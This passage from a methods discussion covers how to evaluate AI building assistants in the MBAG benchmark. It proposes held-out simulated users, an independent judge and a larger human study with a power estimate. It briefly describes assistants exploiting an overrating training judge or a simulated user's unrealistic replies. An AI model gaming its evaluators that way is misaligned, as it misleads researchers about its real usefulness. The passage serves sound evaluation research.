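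The assistants should be tested with a different simulated user from the one they trained with, built from recordings of different people. The 16 participants in the MBAG human study each built a house five times, for 80 episodes in total. If Laidlaw and colleagues kept full recordings, they could train a held-out user on more than four times as much data as the original users. That user might be unusually efficient, since participants built the same house repeatedly, but its habits would at least come from other people. If the ranking of the assistants changed with the new user, the original ranking probably depended on the training partner.

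Outside MBAG, there is no blueprint to show whether an action was right, so the test also needs a judge that wasn't used in training. Otherwise an assistant can keep an unfair advantage by producing whatever the training judge tends to overrate.

The simulated user will also become less realistic as training changes the assistant. If it was trained on old conversations, its training data doesn't show how people respond to the new assistant's behaviour, and the assistant may learn to exploit the simulated user's unrealistic replies. The May study suggests starting simulations from points in real conversations and continuing for only a few turns, or collecting new human data as the assistant improves. Short simulations limit the errors but may end before a clarifying question proves useful. The proposed 60-step clips in MBAG have the same tradeoff.

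Real users are still necessary, and a close comparison would need more of them than the original MBAG study had. Sixteen people were enough to separate AssistanceZero from SFT because the two assistants' average ratings differed by 1.4 points out of 5. If an RLHF assistant averaged 0.4 points below AssistanceZero, and the difference between each person's two ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point across people, researchers would need about 50 people for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. They could first use simulators to choose two or three assistants to test. Each person should also play several sessions with the same assistant, since people may build differently once they know what it will do for them.
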